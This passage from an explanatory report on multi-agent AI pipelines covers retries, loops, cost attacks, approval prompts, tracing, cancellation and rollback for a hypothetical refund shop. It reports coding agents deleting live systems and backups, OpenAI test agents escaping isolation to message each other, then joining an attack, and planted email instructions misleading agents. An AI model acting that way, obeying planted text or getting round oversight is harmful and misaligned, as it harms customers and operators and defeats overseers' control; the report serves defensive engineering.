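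Retries can also turn a slight overload into a serious one. In another of Google's examples, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients retry a second later along with 10,100 new requests, so it rejects 200, then 300. If servers start to crash, returning to the old traffic level may not be enough for the service to recover. With only a tenth of the servers healthy, traffic would have to fall to about a tenth of its normal level.

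Retries prolonged an outage at GitHub on August 17, 2026. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) says that the nearly eight-hour outage began when a component failed to scale with a new peak in traffic. During the recovery, errors in some Copilot services set off a retry loop in users' software, which engineers had to contain before they could safely restore traffic. The newsletter Main Branch attributes the loop to a bug in the VS Code editor and reports that requests rose from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. Neither account attributes the problem to an agent's decision, but agents add to the underlying load. GitHub's report on May's outages (2026) says that AI-assisted and agentic work is driving much of its traffic growth.

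Google recommends retrying at only one layer where possible, waiting longer after each failure and adding some randomness to the wait so that clients don't all retry at once. It also suggests a retry budget, such as 60 retries a minute for each process, after which further requests simply fail. These measures work only if the software can recognise the error. On May 5, GitHub's software hit a rate limit while adding machines but didn't slow down, because its back-off rules didn't cover the response code it received.

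A model may respond to an error by calling the tool again or trying a different one, which adds a layer of retries that is harder to see. When Li added automatic retries beneath the agent, the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The code that runs the tools should therefore count every attempt toward a single limit, whether the model or an automatic retry started it.

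### Messages that always fail and messages that multiply

Some messages fail every time the queue delivers them. Google calls a request a "query of death" if its contents crash the program that handles it. An email attachment that crashes the triage agent's file reader would have the same effect. GitHub had a related problem on August 6, when its machines received jobs that the system had already revoked. The machines kept retrying these jobs instead of taking valid work. In its report on August's outages, GitHub (2026) calls the result a "self-amplifying backlog".

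After a set number of failed deliveries, the main queue stops retrying a message and moves it to a *dead-letter queue* for someone to examine. If the message was a customer's refund request, the refund waits until someone does. An engineer who replays hundreds of these messages at once can cause a new overload.

A dead-letter queue also catches only failures that the software reports. If the triage agent can't understand an email and closes the case with a polite note, the queue records a success. Redelivery before the limit gives an attacker extra chances. If a hostile email makes the run crash whenever the planted instruction fails, four deliveries raise a 1% chance of success to about 3.9% ($1 - 0.99^4$).

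Publish/subscribe systems can multiply messages even when each one is processed successfully. Suppose every change to a support ticket starts three agents, which summarise the ticket, tag it and check its tone. If each agent writes its result on the ticket, the first change leads to 3 runs, then 9, then 27.

### When an agent's output starts it again

The refund pipeline could develop a loop after a small, sensible change. Suppose the shop starts sending a copy of every notification to its support mailbox, so that staff can see what customers have been told:

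1. The notifier emails the customer about the £40 lamp refund and sends a copy to the support mailbox.
2. The mail system produces an event for the new message, which starts the triage agent.
3. The triage agent reads about a refund for a lamp and passes the case on as a refund request.
4. The account agent finds that the shop has already paid and declines to pay again.
5. The notifier tells the customer that the shop has already paid the refund, and another copy goes to the mailbox.

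The process then returns to step 2, and no component reports an error. If each round takes two minutes, the customer receives 240 emails between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. An idempotency key would prevent a second payment but not the emails, because each one is a new event.

Ignoring mail from the shop's own address would stop this loop, but not one that runs through a customer's automatic reply or another company's agent, because each of those replies comes from an outside address.

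A *hop counter* is a more general protection. Ordinary code adds one to a number in the event's metadata each time one event leads to another, and drops the event when the number reaches a limit. The number may be lost when a message leaves the shop as an email and comes back as a reply. The limit also restricts only the length of a chain, not how many events each event can trigger. With the three ticket agents, a limit of five hops would still allow 363 runs. The shop would do better to combine the counter with a limit on each case, such as three notifications per order per day.

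Researchers have deliberately produced a loop between agents. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a person who owned neither of two agents asked them to relay each other's messages, and the agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, but agents in the same tests also started background jobs with no end condition. GenBrain AI's *How We Debugged a 2-Second Relaunch Loop in Our CEO Agent*, a small vendor's account of its own system, describes an inbox-sorting agent that restarted every two seconds without reporting an error.

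In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit. Their tool flagged 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects (about 0.7% of those searched). In one of these projects, an NVIDIA example of a virtual assistant, when the model returned an empty answer, the program added "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and called the model again, with no limit on attempts.

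Many frameworks provide limits, but developers can switch them off or put them in the wrong place. A limit of ten turns per run doesn't help if an outer program keeps starting new runs. The researchers confirmed the loops by reading code, so the count doesn't show how often they run out of control in practice. Their method also covers only loops visible in a project's source code. It would probably miss the loop between the notifier and the triage agent, which depends partly on the mail system's settings.

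### Attacks on the bill

An attacker can make an agent expensive to run without getting it to follow a planted instruction. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can only submit ordinary input, such as a ticket or a document. Of their 68 confirmed loops, 65 could run up the owner's bill for model calls. Even without a loop, the GitInject attack made a project pay up to $1.11 to review one pull request, so 1,000 such requests could cost up to $1,110. OWASP calls this type of risk "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list for language-model applications.

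A spending cap limits the bill, but an attacker who uses up the allowance stops the service for everyone else. Separate caps for each sender make this harder, though an attacker can open more accounts. Before starting a model, the refund shop could also use ordinary code to check that an email comes from a customer with a recent order. That costs almost nothing per message, but a customer who writes from a different address would have to wait for a person.

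Caps also need the right value. On August 26, a burst of events overloaded a database behind GitHub Actions. GitHub had no automatic way to slow incoming work when the database was under stress, and engineers first set the manual limits slightly too high to protect it. GitHub plans to add an automatic circuit breaker.

### Circuit breakers and quiet failures

A *circuit breaker* is code that stops sending requests to a component after too many have failed, then tries again later. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* gives 10% failures as an example threshold. It warns that the abrupt switch between normal operation and a full stop is hard to test, and that recovery may take longer because the breaker also blocks requests the component could have handled.

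Another problem is that a misled agent usually returns a well-formed success response. If the account agent accepts a false claim about the desk, the payment provider reports a successful £400 refund, and the circuit breaker has no error to count.

An average error rate can hide even real errors. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an Amazon agent that investigates alarms, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. If all the reads succeeded and all the other calls failed, the overall error rate would be 3.1%, below a 10% threshold. GitHub now measures failures to merge, review and comment on pull requests separately, because many successful reads could hide them.

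For the refund pipeline, a breaker could use signals from the business as well as from the software:

| Signal | Fault it might reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refund total for the hour is far above normal | Repeated false claims or a misread policy | A faulty batch of lamps |
| Many runs or emails concern one order | A loop or repeated delivery | A long dispute with a customer |
| Refunds for returned goods have no warehouse scan | False information about returns | Scans arrive late |
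| The pipeline fails test cases with known answers | A harmful change to a prompt or model | A test uses an old policy |
| Cost per completed case rises sharply | A cost attack or excessive retries | Customers send longer documents |

These signals are engineering judgements based on ordinary monitoring, not results from tests on agents. A single fraudulent refund would not trip any of the volume limits. An attacker could also trip a breaker on purpose to stop legitimate refunds, so it may be better for the breaker to pause only large payments.

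Separate resource pools stop one kind of work from taking all the capacity. Google describes a service with 1,000 workers that receives 1,000 requests a second, each taking a tenth of a second, so about 100 workers are normally busy. If 5% of the requests hang until a 100-second deadline, they would need 5,000 workers, and about 80% of all requests fail. Google suggests shorter deadlines and a limit on any one client's share, such as 25% of the workers. Agent runs can last minutes, so the shop might reserve some workers for payments and others for investigations. This leaves some capacity idle, and the pools may still share a database or a model provider's quota. Separate pools also don't prevent a wrong payment.

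In a staged rollout, the operator sends a small share of events to a new version before sending it the rest. This limits the harm from an obvious fault but can miss a rare one. If the shop gives a new prompt 5% of its 200 daily requests, and the prompt mishandles one request in 1,000, the first mistake will take 100 days on average to appear. The shop also can't control when an attacker's emails arrive, which may be after the rollout is complete.

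### Outages involving automated agents

Amazon's cloud business had an interruption in December 2025, and its cause is still disputed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. According to the report, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

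Amazon says the cause was user error, not AI, and specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the interruption was brief and limited to one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected its cloud services. Amazon also told reporters that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

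These accounts of the December interruption conflict more about blame than about what happened, since Amazon's quoted statements don't deny that Kiro made the change. Narrower permissions might have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent chose, but a person with the agent's permissions might have chosen a less drastic repair. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which would help whether the problem was the permissions or the agent's choice.

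In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to rental businesses. The founder, lifeof_jer, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the data and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the company's infrastructure provider. The founder also blames failures at two vendors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. A rate cap or an error-based circuit breaker would not have helped, because there was only one call and it succeeded. Keeping the backups under a separate credential would have limited the loss.

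On May 26, 2026, GitHub's automated account-review system wrongly suspended the service account that GitHub Actions uses to run workflows. No newly queued run could start for 96 minutes. The outage also disrupted Copilot's code review and coding agent, which depend on Actions. GitHub doesn't say whether the review system used a language model. It has since listed the service accounts that automated systems may not suspend, and this rule works however the system reaches its decision.

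None of these operators describes one agent misleading another, which is the main concern of OWASP's category. OWASP's scoring guide ranks cascading failures third among ten risks for agents, based on experts' assessments of severity rather than a count of incidents. Some outages may also be mislabelled. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some recent system failures came from patches for security flaws that AI had uncovered. The evidence for long cascades between agents therefore still comes mostly from laboratory tests and experience with ordinary distributed systems.

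Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts that an agent will meet a problem it can't solve and make it worse with each attempted repair, so that people have to untangle the agent's changes as well as the original fault. Hochstein still expects agents to handle many incidents successfully. Amazon's alarm agent avoids much of this risk by mainly investigating. In the case Somarouthu describes, it produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes in the middle of the night and left the on-call engineer to decide what to do.

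## Approval, tracing and recovery

Some companies go further than Amazon does with its alarm agent and let an agent prepare the whole change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two examples. Adobe's agents build and check pricing pages, then send engineers finished pull requests to review. At Nuro, a self-driving company, research agents work overnight and have their pull requests ready by morning. Nobody has to watch these runs, but a person still decides whether to accept the result.

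This works only if the agent can't supply the approval itself. In the refund pipeline, the account agent could put a proposed refund in a queue, and the payment credential would work only for refunds that a manager had approved. If the payments agent could use the credential without that approval, it could bypass the manager, as Cline's intruder bypassed an approval step with an npm token. An agent that can only propose actions can still mislead the person who decides on them, as happened in GitInject's code reviews.

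### Choosing what a person decides

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one set of rules blocks actions that are never acceptable, another allows low-risk actions, and a person decides the rest. The rules sort actions by how hard they are to undo and how much damage they could do. Reid and colleagues would also ask a person about actions that are unusual or reach outside the organisation. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automated checks for all his own code, but returns to manual review when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request.

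The refund shop might sort its actions like this:

| Action | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read the customer's own orders | Allow |
| Refund up to £50 for an item that passes the code checks | Allow |
| Refund more than £50, or any refund based on a claim of damage | Ask a manager |
| Send a refund to a new bank account | Refuse |

A manager who spent three minutes on each of the shop's 200 daily requests would need ten hours. If the rules sent only one request in ten to the manager, the work would take an hour. But a customer who wrote at 10 p.m. would still wait until the manager arrived in the morning.

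### What the approver needs to see

When the account agent asks a manager for approval, the manager needs to see the exact call that will run. A summary such as "desk refund, approved by finance" is useless as a safeguard, because planted text that fooled the agent would also shape its summary.

Even an approval prompt that shows the exact call may not tell the user enough to judge it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 failure reports that the second paper examined. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect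 on the files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. A £400 refund to the original card looks normal until the manager learns that the only evidence of finance's approval is the customer's own email. The shop's code should therefore show four things:

- the order, amount and destination in the call;
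- the email that started the case, in its original words;
- the source of each claim behind the refund, such as "approved by finance: customer's email, no matching finance record";
- whether the shop can reverse the action, which *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests adding to permission prompts.

The approval should also apply only to that call, including its amount.

### Approval by habit

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands in those prompts are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. This suggests that they think harder about plans, though they may reject many of them because they want something different rather than something safer.

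In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic has an interest in these results because it used them to justify replacing most prompts with its own automated classifier. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, and might have been more careful if they had. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. But software can recognise an obviously destructive command more easily than a false claim about a desk. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026)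 notes that automated reviewers have missed some cases in deliberately ambiguous requests.

Approval prompts also slow users down. Anthropic reports that business users of the classifier produce about 25% more pull requests, although the teams that adopted it may already have been more active. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the agents down or adding reviewers when the queue exceeds it. They also suggest slipping known errors into the queue. If the shop adds one false refund a week and the manager approves most of them, the approval step isn't working.

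### Actions that continue during a pause

Pausing one action for approval may not stop the agent's other actions. Suppose the agent asks to pay a refund and, in the same step, tells the notifier to announce it. The payment waits for a manager's approval, but the email goes out. If the manager then refuses, the customer has already read that the money is coming.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Sajjad Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks with scripted workflows. Five of them, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, can pause for approval before an action, but in all five, another action in the same step could run during the pause. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 such actions ran during the pause, while none of the 363 actions that depended on the approval ran early.

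How often this matters depends on the model and task. GPT-4o combined actions in this way in 14% of runs on ten tasks that Khan wrote to make it possible. In more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the problem didn't arise. Khan's fix is a gate outside the framework that holds actions until the person decides. It blocked all the violations in the tests, but it can hold only the actions that the developer routes through it.

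### Following an event through the pipeline

When a refund goes wrong, someone has to trace its origin. The original email has an identifier, but each agent then writes new messages and starts new runs. Ordinary code should therefore copy the email's identifier into every later message, tool call and log entry, along with the identifier of the step that led to it. Reid and colleagues recommend recording agents' actions, hand-offs and intermediate outputs, with a separate identity for each running copy of an agent.

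For the desk fraud, the log might contain these entries, all marked with the same email identifier:

| Entry | Actor | Follows from | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail system | – | A customer's email arrived |
| 2 | Triage agent, run 52 | 1 | Wrote "desk refund approved by finance" |
| 3 | Account agent, run 90 | 2 | Delegated a £400 refund |
| 4 | Payments agent, run 17 | 3 | Paid £400 |

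An investigator can start at the payment and follow the third column back to the email. The log also has to keep the text each agent read, because "refund approved" alone doesn't show who made the claim. That text includes customers' messages, so the shop has to restrict access to the log.

A complete log may still not show who is accountable. If several teams' agents share an account, the payment provider's records will show only that account. Sometimes the harm comes from several decisions that were each reasonable, with no single faulty step. Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation* and suggest deciding in advance who will answer for the system.

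### Finding the step that went wrong

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could read a failed run and find the mistake. They define a *decisive error* as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, they choose the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}=1} t$$

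Here $i$ is an agent, $t$ is a step, and $\Delta_{i,t}=1$ means that correcting that agent's action at that step would have made the task succeed. In the desk fraud, the triage agent's summary meets this condition if an accurate summary would have led the account agent to refuse.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. With GPT-4o, the best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the exact step was right 14.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero.

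Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model work out which steps used information from earlier ones. It then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects before choosing the decisive error. On the same 184 failures, it found the right agent in 68.5% to 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7%, depending on the model. The same models found the exact step in only 14.7% to 17.9% of cases when they read the whole log once, so most of the gain came from the method rather than the models.

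The simple method may be enough when a person will check the log anyway. It came within three steps of the error 61% to 73% of the time, compared with 69% to 72% for DeFA. If the pipeline recorded which message led to which action, the model would not have to infer some of those links.

Scores are higher on a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, but they may be misleading. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the dataset's 12,326 failures were created by inserting errors into successful runs. In a sample of 300, DeFA found the exact step in 76% to 80% of cases, compared with 68% to 72% for a single reading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that the dataset contains cues that can reveal the answer. It is safer to assume that these tools are right about half the time on natural failures, which makes them useful for deciding where to look first but not who is to blame.

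### Stopping work in progress

Suppose a manager notices the false finance claim after the account agent has sent its refund request but before the payments agent has acted. The manager cancels the account agent's run, which ends its process, and the software revokes its token. But the request is still in the queue, and the payments agent has its own credential, so it still pays the refund.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a similar case to show that none of these measures proves that the work has stopped. Its protocol stops issuing authority for the cancelled task, adds a final check wherever an action takes effect, and accounts for every message still in transit. If any evidence is missing, it reports the result as indeterminate. In a small test with no real outside services, a scheduled action still went through when the task was only cancelled,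 but the final check blocked it.

Sub-agents can also keep running after their supervisor has ended, "invisibly and ungoverned" as Reid and colleagues describe it. They recommend that a supervisor's shutdown also stop its sub-agents, and that each sub-agent have a time limit in case the shutdown signal never arrives. Platform-wide caps on the number of sub-agents limit the damage if both measures fail. In long chains, a change in permissions must interrupt work already under way, because a check made at the start of the task will be out of date.

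Stopping every delegate can go too far. The payments agent also serves other customers, whose refunds have nothing to do with the fraud. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing authority only from agents that have no other valid source of it. If $G$ is the graph of delegations and $e$ is the one being withdrawn, those agents are

$$\text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}),$$

the ones that authority could reach before the change but not after it. The payments agent would keep working, so the shop must still block the fraudulent case itself.

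Cancellation may fail inside a single agent too. In all six frameworks Khan tested, some actions could take effect after the software reported that the run had stopped.

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) selects what to stop using a record of what each agent has read. In one test, a planner in a smart home gave an assistant a corrupted schedule, and the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. Rejecting the schedule at that point had no effect, and 13 wrong lamp commands still went out. Blocking every device stopped the wrong commands, but also stopped ten correct ones from an unrelated automation agent. Airlock blocked the 13 wrong commands and let the ten correct ones through. Its default setting also paused the assistant, which had already read the corrupted schedule. A more selective setting only withdrew the assistant's control of the lamp, so the assistant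 kept giving users wrong answers.

The same paper describes a real failure to stop agents. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests used credentials for a shared software repository to exchange messages, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them. Halting the experiments and wiping the repository didn't end the communication. Within two days, new agents had built another message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face.

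After a stop, legitimate work needs a point to resume from. In their simulated settlement, Marsden and colleagues killed agents mid-task and erased their private memory. The central ledger still showed which duties remained, so the agents could resume them. The refund shop could likewise keep each case's status in a database, so a new run doesn't have to rely on the old agent's notes.

### Undoing what an agent did

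A *saga* is a method from database engineering for work that spans several systems. It pairs each step $T_i$ with a compensating action $C_i$. If step $T_j$ fails, the software runs

$$C_{j-1},\; C_{j-2},\; \dots,\; C_1$$

to reverse the earlier steps, starting with the latest. In an example from Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a train. If the train booking fails, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller may still owe cancellation fees, so compensation doesn't always restore the original position.

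Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems, not on real bookings. In one, a family has to replan Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Without SagaLLM, Claude 3.7 scheduled the host to leave home with the turkey in the oven, although the instructions required someone to watch it. SagaLLM stores such requirements outside the model and has separate agents check each new plan. The tests support its approach to replanning, but they don't show how reliably it would reverse actions in outside systems.

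A saga, like an error-based circuit breaker, responds only to reported failures. A wrongly paid desk refund therefore stands until a person or a later check finds the mistake.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work. The software saves the agent's context and working files at each step. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses a checkpoint, and the software restores the context and files from that point and adds a note about what went wrong. With GPT-5.4, this raised success from 62.2% to 87.8% on 82 long engineering tasks that the researchers adapted from existing benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, success rose less, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

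On the 82 tasks, success fell to 43.9% when the software didn't restore the files and to 51.2% without the note. But in those tasks the agent learned after each attempt which requirement it had failed, and the refund pipeline gets no such message when it accepts a false claim. If planted text caused the problem, a note written by the misled agent could also carry the attacker's instruction back to the checkpoint.

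AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. If the account agent paid a refund and then went back to an earlier checkpoint, the money would still be gone, but the restored context would not show the payment. Unless the note mentioned it, the agent might pay again, so the payment provider would still need an idempotency key to recognise the repeat.

Some actions can't really be reversed. The shop can ask a customer to return £400, but once money or data has reached another organisation, getting it back depends on that organisation's cooperation, a contract or the courts. Replacing a leaked key prevents further use if staff revoke the right one, which Cline's staff at first failed to do. It doesn't recover anything someone has already copied.

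For such actions, the shop can add a delay before the final step. The agents could prepare a large refund at 2 a.m., and the payment software could hold it until a manager arrives at 9. An honest customer would wait seven hours longer, but the shop could still cancel a fraudulent refund before any money was sent.
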